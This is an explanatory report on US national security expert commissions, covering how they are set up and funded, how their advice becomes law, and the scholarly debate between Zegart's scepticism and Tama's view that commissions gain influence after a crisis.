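# Do Expert Commissions Change Technology and Security Policy? The Record on Terrorism, Cyber, Biodefense and AI

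## What an expert commission is and how its advice becomes policy

An expert commission is a temporary panel, with at least one private citizen among its members, that a government creates by law or executive order to study a problem and report on it. It can recommend policy but cannot enact it. American presidents have used such panels for more than a century. Theodore Roosevelt appointed them on public lands, inland waterways and monetary policy, and Congress followed in 1947 with a commission, led by former president Herbert Hoover, on shrinking the federal government. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, the political scientist Jordan Tama (2011) dates the turn toward foreign policy and security to 1983. By his count, Congress created 29 of the 45 national security panels that began between 1993 and 2011. More recent panels have dealt with cyberattacks, artificial intelligence and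 biotechnology.

People who study these panels and people who have served on them disagree about how much the panels change policy, partly because a recommendation can become policy in several ways, some of them slow and hard to trace.

### What separates a commission from similar bodies

A congressional committee consists of sitting members of Congress, and it can write bills and send them to the full House or Senate. A commission can at most give a draft to a legislator, who need not act on it. A standing advisory board, such as the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, advises year after year, while a commission closes after delivering its report. A regulator, unlike a commission, makes rules that companies must obey. A body's name doesn't always show which type it is, since the Federal Communications Commission is a regulator and some true commissions are called a "task force" or "study group."

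US law does not define "congressional commission." The Congressional Research Service, which does research for legislators, uses five criteria in *Congressional Commissions* (2026): Congress establishes the body, it is temporary, its role is advisory or commemorative, members of Congress appoint at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. The service found 174 such commissions in laws passed from 1989 through 2025. That count includes panels that planned anniversaries, such as the centennial of Route 66, so somewhat fewer advised on policy.

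A president or department head creates an executive commission, which usually reports only to that person. A commission can have features of both types. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence by statute in 2018 but placed it in the executive branch, and a court later decided a lawsuit about its meetings on the basis of that placement.

### Appointments, money and powers

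Party leaders in Congress usually name most members of a congressional commission, and the exact split between the parties matters. The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) had ten members, with no more than five from either party and no serving government officials. Its report was unanimous. Congress gave Democratic leaders six of the ten seats on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission of 2009, and all four Republican appointees voted against the report. Andy Wright and colleagues, who compared six commissions for the legal website *Just Security* in 2021, suggest using these two as guides when writing a new commission's statute. The two commissions also differed in subject and in time available, so the split in seats may not fully explain why one agreed and the other didn't.

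The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to devise a strategy against cyberattacks, had a different mix of members, with four legislators, four executive branch officials and six people from outside government, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). FDD, a Washington research institute, houses the successor body that tracks and promotes the commission's recommendations. The memo relies heavily on interviews with the commission's own members and staff.

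Most commissioners are unpaid, apart from travel expenses, so the cost is mainly staff. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus 2022) puts the total cost of a commission at several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million. The 9/11 Commission, near the top of that range, had a full-time staff of about 75. Many commissions also use detailees, who are government employees on temporary loan from an agency.

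Congress can give a commission its own appropriation or tell an agency to fund it. Agency money sometimes arrives faster, but it can make a panel look dependent on the department it is examining. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, Congress set rules for investigating future accidents and barred NASA from lending staff to the investigators.

Nearly all commissions may hold hearings, and most that study federal programs may request information from agencies. The statutes seldom say what happens if an agency refuses. A commission with subpoena power can legally order an agency to produce documents or testify, but Straus found only 12 congressional commissions since 1989 with that power, including the 9/11 and Solarium commissions. Legislators have hesitated to give this power to unelected private citizens. The 9/11 Commission issued just three subpoenas to government bodies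 (the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City) and resolved all three without going to court. Its chair and vice chair later said that the threat of a subpoena alone was a strong incentive to cooperate.

A commission's access to secrets depends on bargaining as well as law. The White House at first resisted showing the 9/11 Commission the president's daily intelligence briefs. Under a compromise in early 2004, a four-person team read the items the commission had requested and wrote a 7,000-word report on the most important ones for the other members. *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) describes a less obvious source of information, the knowledge that commissioners and staff bring from earlier jobs. This helps explain why former officials are so common on these panels.

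### Which meetings the public may attend

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it was concerned that advisory panels had multiplied and were operating inconsistently and opaquely. The act covers panels that a president or agency establishes or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), a panel must file a charter stating its mission and have a fair balance of viewpoints among its members. It must announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, open the meeting to the public and keep detailed minutes. It may close a session for certain reasons, such as to protect trade secrets. Members may also meet privately to do research or draft papers for a later meeting, so much of the work can still happen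 out of public view.

Whether the act applies to a congressional commission depends largely on who appoints most of its members and who receives its report. Congress often settles this in the commission's statute, as it did when it exempted the commission on weapons of mass destruction that it created in 2007.

Congress did not exempt the AI commission from the open-meeting law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued in 2019, complaining that the commission had met several times behind closed doors and published no notices, agendas or minutes. The government argued that a body already subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request existing records, could not also be subject to the open-meeting law. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a federal district judge in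 Washington ruled that both laws applied. According to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020), the commission held that meeting on July 20, 2020. Its final report was due about eight months later.

### The routes from advice to policy

If a commission recommends a new federal office to coordinate defenses against some danger, nobody has to respond. Congress has made a partial exception for military base closures. On five occasions, it gave a commission's list a fast-track procedure so that individual members could not remove their own districts' bases. Ordinary commissions have no such procedure, and their proposals need a sponsor.

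The sponsor may be a legislator who writes the office into a bill. The US Commission on National Security/21st Century, known as Hart-Rudman after its two chairmen, warned in January 2001 of a direct attack on American soil, and the new administration largely ignored it. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman had the chairmen testify before his committee, then introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, with about 180,000 employees from some 22 organizations. Such a statute takes a long time to pass, but it is hard to undo because only another statute can repeal it.

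A president can act faster by executive order, within the limits of existing law. But the next president can revoke the order, so supporters of a policy often want Congress to write it into law afterward. President Biden's 2023 order on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology followed this path, though it did not originate with a commission. Congress gave the Treasury Department clear statutory authority over such investment in December 2025. Some recommendations need only a presidential decision. In Tama's account, a commission on the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut hastened President Reagan's withdrawal of American troops from Lebanon.

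An agency may also already have the authority it needs to adopt a recommendation. Wright and colleagues report that a commission on the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, persuaded the agency's leaders to adopt its proposed reforms. Such changes attract little notice, and a count of new laws would miss them. Other recommendations are chiefly requests for money. After the 1998 attacks on US embassies, commission reports helped build support for a large increase in spending on diplomatic security, which Congress could provide through an appropriation.

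A government may reject a commission's advice and a later one adopt it. The Iraq Study Group, made up of five Republicans and five Democrats, proposed in 2006 that US forces in Iraq move from combat to training and gradually withdraw. President Bush rejected its main proposals. Barack Obama, then a senator, embraced them, and Tama credits them with guiding his policy as president. In 2007 the group would have looked like a failure. The long delay also makes its influence harder to establish, since Obama had other reasons to want troops out of Iraq.

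### Why a new office can stand empty

Federal programs usually need two decisions from Congress. An authorization creates the program or allows it to continue, and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation provides the money. Different committees write the two kinds of bill, so a commission has to persuade both groups of legislators.

The Antideficiency Act, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, forbids agencies to commit more money than Congress has given them or to break the conditions attached to it. A law can therefore create our imaginary office, list its duties and give its director a title while leaving it unable to pay anyone. The office might borrow a few staff from other agencies or draw on another account if the law allows. Otherwise it must wait for Congress to provide money. At that point the recommendation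 has been adopted, in the sense that a law accepts it, but it has not been implemented, which requires staff, money and authority to do the work.

Commissions can also have trouble getting access to their own funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* (2026) describes the Afghanistan War Commission, whose first money was part of a lump sum for the Defense Department. The commission took more than a year after the appropriation to arrange access to the money, and it delayed its first official meeting so that its deadline would not start running before it had funds.

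### The annual defense bill

Most bills never become law, so advocates look for a legislative vehicle, a bill likely to pass to which they can attach their proposals. In security policy, their favorite is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year with support from both parties. A proposal that would never get floor time on its own can become law as part of the NDAA. The version enacted in December 2025 was 1,259 pages long and included rules on investment in China and new powers for local police against drones. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the NDAA.

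Congress uses the NDAA both to create commissions and to enact their advice. The version passed in 2018 created the Solarium and AI commissions, and the one passed in 2021 created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. A commission's staff can plan around the bill's annual schedule. FDD reports that 22 Solarium provisions entered the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, nine months after the commission's report. Two of its commissioners, Senator Angus King and Representative Jim Langevin, sat on the armed services committees that draft the bill.

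This route favors proposals with some connection to defense and sponsors who sit on the relevant committees. The NDAA is an authorization, so an office it creates still needs funding from another bill.

### Four views of what makes the difference

One view is that commissions change little because politicians create them to postpone a hard decision or escape blame for it, and can then ignore the report.

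Tama is the leading proponent of the view that commissions work after crises. In this view, a disaster weakens the defenders of existing arrangements, and a report from respected members of both parties then gives reformers a plan they can pass.

Solarium's staff and supporters argue that a well-designed commission can get its advice adopted without a crisis. They emphasize choices a commission can control, such as including sitting legislators, drafting the bills itself and lobbying for them after the report is out.

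The remaining view is that a commission's influence depends on the interests behind it. On this view, proposals that bring money or authority to powerful agencies and companies are adopted, while those that would restrain them stall, however well the commission did its work.

The table lists the main commissions that bear on this dispute and, where an established count exists, the number of recommendations in each main report. These counts are a rough measure at best, since one recommendation may be to create a department and another to conduct a study.

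| Commission | Creator | Created | Main report | Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commission on National Security/21st Century (Hart-Rudman) | Secretary of Defense | 1998 | January 2001 | National security strategy and organization | 50 |
| National Commission on Terrorism (Bremer) | Congress | 1998 | June 2000 | Counterterrorism policy | – |
| National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (9/11 Commission) | Congress | 2002 | July 2004 | The September 11 attacks | 41 |
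| Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism (Graham-Talent) | Congress | 2007 | December 2008 | Nuclear and biological threats | 13 |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | Congress | 2018 | March 2020 | Cybersecurity strategy | 82 |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Congress | 2018 | March 2021 | AI and national security | – |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Congress | 2021 | April 2025 | Biotechnology and national security | 49 |

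## The view that commissions change little

Critics make two separate arguments against commissions. The first concerns the motives for creating them, which journalists have long complained about. The second, made in most detail by the political scientist Amy Zegart, is that even if everyone involved is sincere, the agencies, legislators and presidents who would have to act on a commission's advice usually have reasons not to.

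### Motives for appointing a commission

In *The Buck Stops Here*, a column for *Time*, Hugh Sidey wrote that the presidential commission is at times "the refuge of a timid and hesitant Chief Executive" and that most commission reports are "unread or unheeded or both." A president under pressure can appoint a panel quickly and cheaply. The appointment looks like action, it postpones a decision until the report arrives, and the report may blame someone else. Max Holland's *Commission the Truth*, a review of Kenneth Kitts's book on commissions as damage control, describes them as temporary shelter from political storms.

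Critics said much the same of the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President George W. Bush created to examine the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama calls Bush's motivation "deeply political" and reports that many commentators thought the panel existed only to shift blame from the White House to the intelligence agencies.

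A commission can also embarrass the president who appointed it and still change little. After the Detroit riots of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson created a commission on civil disorders under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. Its report blamed white institutions for the ghetto and implied that Johnson's social programs weren't working. The report sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy, according to *The Wilson Quarterly* (2011).

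President Reagan set up the Grace Commission in 1982 to find waste in government. Its executive committee of 161 business executives delivered nearly 2,500 recommendations in January 1984 and then disbanded. Many of the proposals, such as deep cuts to federal pensions, needed Congress to act, and Congress wasn't interested. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Presidential Reform Commissions* (2024) cites the Reagan Presidential Library's admission that the government never implemented most of the recommendations. The most notable exception was the closing of unneeded military bases.

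Zegart doubts that bad motives explain much in security policy. She examined 668 commissions created from 1981 to 2001 and classed 61% of those on foreign policy and 32% of those on domestic policy as "information commissions," which work out of public view to give senior officials new facts or ideas. If she is right, most security panels have a sincere purpose, so their failures need another explanation.

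### How Zegart counted

In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) traced what happened to a decade of proposals for reforming US intelligence before September 11. She started with 14 studies that congressional investigators had listed after the attacks. She dropped two that came out after September 11, three with classified reports, and two on agencies outside her project. She found five more through a directory of government advisory bodies and interviews with officials and experts. Her final set was 12 unclassified studies, issued between January 1991 and September 2001, on the CIA, the FBI, the intelligence agencies as a whole, or counterterrorism.

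The twelve contained 559 recommendations. Zegart removed 20 that proposed no definite action or dealt narrowly with saving money, and another 25 whose outcome she couldn't determine after asking three key sources. Of the remaining 514, 340 concerned intelligence.

Zegart read government documents to learn what became of the recommendations. Between June 2003 and January 2005, she also interviewed people who had worked on the studies and officials in the affected agencies. For each recommendation, at least two sources judged whether the government had carried it out fully, partly or not at all. When they disagreed, Zegart recorded the more favorable answer, so any errors should tend to overstate progress.

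| Outcome before September 11 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Even some of the 35 successes merely asked for further study. The number is unclear because the book mentions "several," while Zegart's blog post *9/11* (2007) describes most of the 35 that way.

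The advice was also fairly consistent. Four problems accounted for 287 of the 340 recommendations, or 84%: personnel and information sharing (106), coordination among agencies (94), setting priorities (56) and using human spies (31). The 9/11 Commission and a joint inquiry by the congressional intelligence committees later identified the same weaknesses. It is therefore hard to argue that officials ignored the recommendations because they were bad.

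Zegart's method shows whether someone carried out a proposal, but not whether the study was the reason. An agency might have planned the change anyway, so the 10% figure may overstate how much these studies directly achieved before the attacks.

### Why so little happened

Zegart organizes her explanation around the three ways to change an agency. The agency can reform itself, the president can order a change, or Congress can pass a law.

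Agencies rarely reform themselves, in her account, because employees grow attached to familiar routines and specialized units don't know what other units are doing. Intelligence agencies also have little fear of going bankrupt if they fail to adapt, as a business might. In the late 1990s George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, announced that officers must serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks, as three of the twelve studies had recommended. Every agency ignored the rule, including the CIA, which Tenet ran.

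Presidents want effective agencies, but they have little time and political capital, and voters don't reward them for reorganizing the CIA. They also face opposition from inside their own administrations. The defense secretary controlled more than 80% of intelligence spending, so a president who wanted a stronger intelligence director had to take money and authority from the Pentagon. Zegart found that no president attempted major intelligence reform between 1947 and September 2001, even though dozens of investigations identified problems.

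Legislators gain few votes from this kind of work either, and many have something to lose. A powerful intelligence director would weaken the Pentagon agencies that the Armed Services Committees oversee, which would reduce the committees' own influence. When intelligence reform bills began to advance in 1992 and 1996, senior defense officials wrote to the committees' chairmen to object, and the letters helped kill both bills. In 2002, an intelligence committee staffer complained to Zegart, "We're a subcommittee of armed services. They swallow our bills."

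A law also needs several majorities in both houses, which gives opponents repeated chances to block or weaken it. Zegart concludes that resistance grows with the size of the proposed change. On this theory, a commission can get a minor procedure changed, but its main proposal, usually the reason for having a commission, will probably fail. Distinguished members don't help much, because they don't change anyone else's incentives.

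### The Aspin-Brown inquiry

The Aspin-Brown Commission of 1995–96 made more intelligence recommendations than any other commission in Zegart's set. It grew out of the battle of Mogadishu in October 1993, in which 18 American soldiers died. President Clinton fired his defense secretary, Les Aspin, and then appointed him to lead a White House advisory board on intelligence. Aspin wanted to investigate the intelligence failures behind the battle. Senator John Warner of Virginia, where the CIA has its headquarters, wanted a panel that would restore the agency's reputation after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. They compromised on a joint commission. Aspin chaired it first, followed by Harold Brown, another former defense secretary.

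Loch Johnson, a political scientist, served on the commission's staff as Aspin's assistant. In *The Aspin-Brown Intelligence Inquiry* (2004), he recalls a senior staff member remarking midway through the inquiry that the panel was all about "gaining time." He also reports that shortly before the report came out, Warner was pleased that calls to cut intelligence had faded, and congratulated Brown on fulfilling "the original objective."

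The report proposed only small additions to the intelligence director's powers. Congress gave the director new deputies and a larger management staff, while the Pentagon and the Armed Services Committees blocked anything stronger. Johnson concluded that the inquiry left the intelligence agencies "largely unaffected." But he credited it with a few later results, including staff cuts and Tenet's disclosure of the total intelligence budget, though Tenet soon stopped disclosing it.

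Eight years later, Johnson gave Aspin-Brown more credit. In Holsti, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book, he argued that researchers can miss dull but important administrative changes, especially in secret agencies. He said Aspin-Brown had helped to bring about the staff cuts and budget disclosure, and also to consolidate satellite surveillance, improve contact between intelligence officers and policymakers, and strengthen the intelligence director's role. He was criticizing Tama's ratings of commissions, but the objection also applies to Zegart's count.

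The objection is reasonable, though Johnson's own evidence for it is weak. In 2004 he had listed the satellite consolidation among the steps that agency leaders took themselves, and written that the director's powers "remained stunted." He was also assessing a commission he had worked for. Zegart's interviews with agency officials should have revealed quiet changes that matched a specific recommendation. They could have missed changes that a commission encouraged more loosely, through its hearings or private conversations, and there is no good estimate of how many there were.

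### Problems with the sample

A larger difficulty is that most of the 340 recommendations didn't come from commissions.

| Type of study | Studies and their intelligence recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | Aspin-Brown (38), Deutch (17), Gilmore (14), Bremer (12), Webster (10), Hart-Rudman (6) | 97 |
| Government studies | House Intelligence Committee staff (74), FBI strategic plan (54), National Performance Review (35) | 163 |
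| Think-tank studies | National Institute for Public Policy (34), Council on Foreign Relations (29), 20th Century Fund (17) | 80 |

Zegart's totals don't show how the 72 recommendations that led to some action divide among these groups. In principle, all or none of them could have come from commissions. The 79% figure is therefore not a failure rate for commissions, although it is easy to misread as one. The other studies were also not much like commissions. The FBI plan was the bureau's advice to itself. The National Performance Review was Vice President Al Gore's effort to streamline the government, and it relied on 250 career civil servants. It claimed to have carried out more than half of its 1,250 initial proposals across all agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation treats that claim with some caution but still considers the result a success.

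The selection may also have excluded a success. Zegart dropped two panels because of their subject, and one was a 2000 commission on the National Reconnaissance Office. This appears to be the commission that Wright and colleagues credit with persuading the office's leaders to adopt its reforms.

The recommendations overlap, too. Four of the studies recommended that the CIA abolish or review its 1995 guidelines on recruiting informants suspected of human rights abuses. The guidelines stayed in place until after September 11, so one decision by the CIA could account for several entries under "no action." A few proposals also conflicted. Nine studies called for more aggressive human intelligence and one called for less, so the government couldn't have followed them all.

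Lack of time explains little of the inaction. The Hart-Rudman report came out less than eight months before the attacks, but 281 of the 340 recommendations dated from 1998 or earlier. Even if all 59 later recommendations led to nothing, 209 of the earlier 281 (74%) still produced no action after more than three years.

A separate assessment that excludes think tank studies reaches a similar conclusion. In *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947*, a monograph on the CIA's website, Michael Warner and J. Kenneth McDonald (2005) examined 14 major official studies. They judged that only four, those of 1949, 1971, 1976 and 2004, had substantial success in promoting the changes they proposed. All four fall outside the decade that Zegart studied.

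### After September 11

Zegart's count stops at the September 11 attacks, and much larger reforms followed. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and in 2004 it created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. Tama finds that commissions often have a substantial effect after a crisis. In the Holsti and colleagues roundtable, he gives two reasons why he and Zegart disagree. She studied a decade in which intelligence reformers had no major crisis to exploit, and she asked whether the government had implemented a proposal, while he asks only whether it adopted one.

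Zegart's last chapter had already addressed the later reforms, arguing that even a catastrophe wasn't enough to bring major change. In November 2001 Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, urged the White House to move three large intelligence agencies out of the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld objected, and the move never happened. The law creating the Department of Homeland Security did not address the main problems at the CIA and FBI. In December 2002 the joint congressional inquiry called for a powerful director of national intelligence, but nothing came of it for a year and a half. When Congress later created the post, the Pentagon's allies weakened its control over budgets and personnel. Within months Rumsfeld issued a directive requiring the Pentagon's agreement before the new director could transfer staff in ways that affected defense intelligence agencies.

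These events support Zegart's account of how opponents dilute a reform. They are weaker evidence for her prediction that the agencies would hardly ever adapt, because the new director had been in place for only about two years when her book came out. Zegart's view seems to have softened since. Ten years after the attacks, she wrote for the Hoover Institution that the creation of the director's office was the most sweeping intelligence restructuring since the founding of the CIA, and that Congress was the least reformed part of the system. In 2019, she and Michael Morell wrote in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* that the agencies' effort to remake themselves after September 11 had "paid off." But *Intel Reform 2001 2009*, an article on the CIA's website, describes the result as a "lukewarm" version of reform.

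The sceptics' case is strongest for quiet periods. During the 1990s, most proposals for major changes in US intelligence failed, whoever made them, and Aspin-Brown's modest results are probably typical of what a commission could then achieve. How far this applies to other subjects is less clear. Zegart notes that security agencies are unusually entangled, so giving one more authority often means taking it from another. A commission on a newer problem might face fewer established agencies with interests to defend.

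Zegart and Tama also agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both think major change usually requires a shock. They disagree about how much change a shock makes possible, and about whether a commission has succeeded when Congress creates the office it proposed but withholds much of the proposed authority.

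## The view that commissions work when a crisis opens the way

Tama opens his book with the Robb-Silberman Commission, the panel on Iraqi weapons that many commentators dismissed as a way for President Bush to shift blame. Its unanimous report in March 2005 made 74 proposals. Bush told agency heads to send their plans for each one to Frances Townsend, his homeland security adviser, who met with them often to press for the changes they disliked. One proposal was to combine the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions and give the new director of national intelligence authority over their budget. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, opposed it. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch along those lines, and the Justice Department had a new national security division. Tama reports that the White House had not considered changes on this scale before the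 commission proposed them. A senior FBI official agreed that the bureau reorganized because of the commission.

Tama argues that such results are common after a crisis, which he defines as a disaster or a government scandal, and uncommon without one. He notes the irony that commissions created to relieve political pressure tend to bring about more reform than those created to change policy.

### How a crisis and a report combine

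In Tama's account, people who want to change policy usually lose in normal times. Agencies defend their territory, the parties distrust each other's proposals, and most important bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A disaster or scandal makes existing arrangements unpopular and puts elected officials under pressure to change something. But these officials often don't know what to change or can't agree on it, as Tama explains in *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* (Good Authority, 2021).

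A commission can supply the missing plan. If respected Republicans and Democrats sign the same report, legislators in both parties have some assurance that its proposals are sound and politically safe to support. Tama calls such a plan a focal point, a term from bargaining theory for an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. In *In Defense of Blue-Ribbon Commissions* (2011), he writes that commissions' compromises rarely satisfy any group fully but are often the most realistic ones available.

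Under this theory, commissions that work fast should have more influence, because political pressure fades. Bush created the Robb-Silberman panel within days of the testimony that embarrassed him. Congress has to pass a law to create a commission, and its leaders may then take months to choose members, who also tend to be more politically divided than a president's appointees. A narrow assignment should also help, because members can agree more easily about one failure than about all of national security, and fewer officials have to accept the result. The independent investigation of the 2012 attack on the US mission in Benghazi, Libya, took only three months.

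Commissioners also have to promote their report. Harold Brown, the second chairman of the Aspin-Brown Commission, told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes "a full-court press with lots of media exposure," and admitted that his panel hadn't made one. William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, said that another commission lacked influence because it had no "one big recommendation" to attract attention. Tama found that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a panel's proposals, so he advises commissions to single out a few, though his data don't clearly show that shorter lists of proposals do better.

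### Why agreement counts for more than expertise

Tama attributes a commission's influence mainly to its political credibility, which comes from its independence, the stature of its members and especially its inclusion of both parties. He thinks technical knowledge usually matters less, partly because most commission proposals are not new. For example, the idea of a director of national intelligence was at least 33 years old when the 9/11 Commission endorsed it. If officials had only lacked information, hearing the same idea again should have made little difference. Tama told reviewers of his book that in such cases a commission adds "a veneer of bipartisan credibility over existing ideas."

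This makes unanimity important, and more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied achieved it. Tama offers several explanations. Many members have left politics and, as former secretary of state James Baker told him, have "no political ax to grind." They spend dozens of hours in private discussion, and some become friends. They also gain little from dissent, because their influence depends largely on the report. A legislator on a congressional committee, by contrast, can get publicity by breaking with colleagues and has other ways to affect policy.

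President Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt had fewer of these advantages. Twelve of its 18 members were serving legislators, and only 11 members approved the final proposals, which Obama and Congress did not adopt. Tama contrasts it with Alan Greenspan's commission of the early 1980s, which gave the White House and congressional Democrats political cover for a compromise when Social Security faced an imminent shortfall. The debt commission lacked both unanimity and a crisis, so the comparison can't show which absence mattered more.

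Christopher Kirchhoff's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Fixing the national security state*, explains credibility differently. It examines the Iraq Study Group and the *Columbia* shuttle accident investigation in detail, with the 9/11 Commission for comparison. Kirchhoff concluded that a commission earns credibility by finding and publicizing the government's errors, which requires an aggressive professional staff, and that eminent members do not guarantee it. If he is right, a president who appoints famous people but gives them few investigators has left out what the commission most needs. His evidence comes from very few panels, though, and he found that even commissions with such staffs usually see only some of their recommendations adopted.

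### How Tama measured influence

Tama's data cover all 51 national security commissions that reported from 1981 through 2006. Each had to report within four years. He left out the base-closing commissions, whose lists the president and Congress can't revise. In the Holsti and colleagues roundtable on the book, Erik Dahl, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, questioned the omission of a report on the 1996 Khobar Towers bombing in Saudi Arabia. Tama had treated the report as one general's work, although the general led a task force. Dahl otherwise thought the selection was sound.

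Tama measured commissions' influence in two ways. He interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and officials who worked on the same issues, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). He also checked whether the government had fully or partly adopted each commission's main recommendations within two years.

The book's statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tests his predictions that commissions have more influence when they follow a crisis, when the executive branch creates them and when their mandate is narrow. It also tests a rival theory that influence depends on expertise. The final chapter, *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, reports that the results supported all three predictions.

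The median rating was 2.95, and the 9/11 Commission had the highest, at 4.61, even though Congress had created it and given it a broad mandate. Tama concluded that how a commission conducts itself can matter more than the conditions under which it was created. The lowest rating, 1.33, went to a commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces, which reported in 1992.

The table gives adoption rates from two later publications. FDD's memo on the Solarium Commission draws on Tama's analysis, and Tama wrote *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed* (Just Security, 2021).

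| Type of commission | Share of recommendations adopted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a crisis | About half | FDD, 2025 |
| Did not follow a crisis | About 31% | FDD, 2025 |
| Issued a unanimous report | About half | Just Security, 2021 |
| Issued a report with dissents | About one-third | Just Security, 2021 |

FDD's wording makes its two figures hard to compare. According to the memo, the government "implemented" about half of the recommendations in the first group and "fully adopted" 31% in the second. Both terms are probably too strong, because Tama's measure did not require implementation and, according to Johnson's review of the book, covered only main recommendations and counted partial adoption. It is also unclear whether "about half" refers to all crisis commissions or only to those that the executive branch created.

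The gap between unanimous and divided commissions probably overstates the effect of agreement. Members can agree more easily on mild proposals, which are also easier to enact, and Tama accepts that getting "anodyne" advice adopted is no great achievement. The traits he studied also tend to occur together. A president responding to a bombing is likely to act quickly and ask a narrow question, and the resulting panel is more likely to agree. Tama controlled for other relevant factors, but 51 cases are too few to measure each one's separate effect very precisely.

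### Problems with the ratings

Some of the people who rated the commissions had served on them and had a reason to be generous. If these members all exaggerated by about the same amount, the bias matters less for comparisons between commissions. But members of commissions that reported after a disaster may have found it easier to take credit for changes that would have happened anyway, which would make crisis commissions look more effective than they were.

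The number of ratings per commission ranged from two to 20, with a median of six. Johnson argued that this was too few to inspire much confidence, and gave the Bremer Commission on terrorism as an example. It scored 3.08, above the median score, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next 18 months. His own former commission, Aspin-Brown, scored 2.78 even though, in his view, it had more lasting effects. If two of a commission's six raters raised their answers by one point, its score would rise by 0.33, more than the 0.30 gap between these two commissions.

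Tama replied that the ratings were meant to capture the quiet administrative changes Johnson had in mind, since the officials he interviewed would have known about them. That is a reasonable defense of using ratings alongside a count of adopted proposals, but it doesn't explain the Bremer score. The raters may have known of real effects that the count missed, or they may have thought well of the panel. The scores can separate the top of the list from the bottom, but small differences in the middle mean little.

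### Separating the commission from the crisis

A more serious problem is that a disaster can cause both a commission and a reform. After a deadly attack, a government will probably change something whether or not a commission tells it to. One would therefore expect a higher adoption rate after crises even if commissions had no influence.

Tama used case studies of eight terrorism commissions to deal with this problem. Two of the commissions followed the bombing of US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998. The executive branch created the Crowe Panel, which helped bring about costly improvements in embassy security. Congress created the Bremer Commission, which had a broader subject and reported in June 2000, almost two years after the attacks. The crisis alone can't explain why the Crowe Panel did better, since both panels followed it. But Congress might well have paid for more embassy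 security without a report, since that is the most natural response to an attack on embassies. The Bremer Commission had the harder job of changing counterterrorism policy in general.

The Robb-Silberman case is more convincing. Officials who had opposed the changes to the FBI and Justice Department had no reason to credit the commission with them unless they believed it was responsible. The scandal over Iraqi weapons created a demand for better intelligence, but it did not by itself require reorganizing the Justice Department, and the White House had not been planning to do so.

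This case doesn't fit Tama's theory perfectly, though. The main obstacle was resistance within Bush's administration, which the president could overrule. The commission on the 1983 Beirut bombing worked in a similar way. According to Reagan officials whom Tama interviewed, its report helped Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who opposed the intervention in Lebanon, in his arguments with colleagues. Glenn Hastedt, a political scientist at James Madison University and the roundtable's third reviewer, notes that Weinberger had sponsored the commission to advance changes he already wanted. In such cases a report helps one side of an internal dispute, and the support of someone powerful may matter more than agreement between the parties.

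Hastedt asked whether every commission needs a champion inside the government. Tama answered that it does, but the champion may appear only after the report is published, as Senator Lieberman did for Hart-Rudman. This makes the theory harder to test, because it is much easier to identify a successful proposal's champion afterward than to predict whether one will appear.

### What the two-year test leaves out

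Tama counts a commission as successful if it leads to new laws or policies, even if they achieve nothing. Dahl thinks this sets the bar "rather low" but does not consider it a flaw. By this measure, the Crowe Panel succeeded because it led to more spending on embassy security. But Dahl points out that neither the embassy bombings nor the panel changed how Americans saw the threat of international terrorism, and the September 11 attacks followed three years later.

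Hastedt wanted to know what happened after proposals were adopted. His example was a civil liberties board that the 9/11 Commission had recommended, which he called "virtually invisible" under both Bush and Obama. He suggested sorting adopted proposals by type, since he expected changes to organizations to be harder to carry out than changes to budgets or personnel. Tama agreed that this would be useful, but replied that commissions have usually closed before implementation begins and can't control it. His reply is fair to the commissioners but less helpful to a legislator deciding whether to create a commission, who presumably wants the problem solved.

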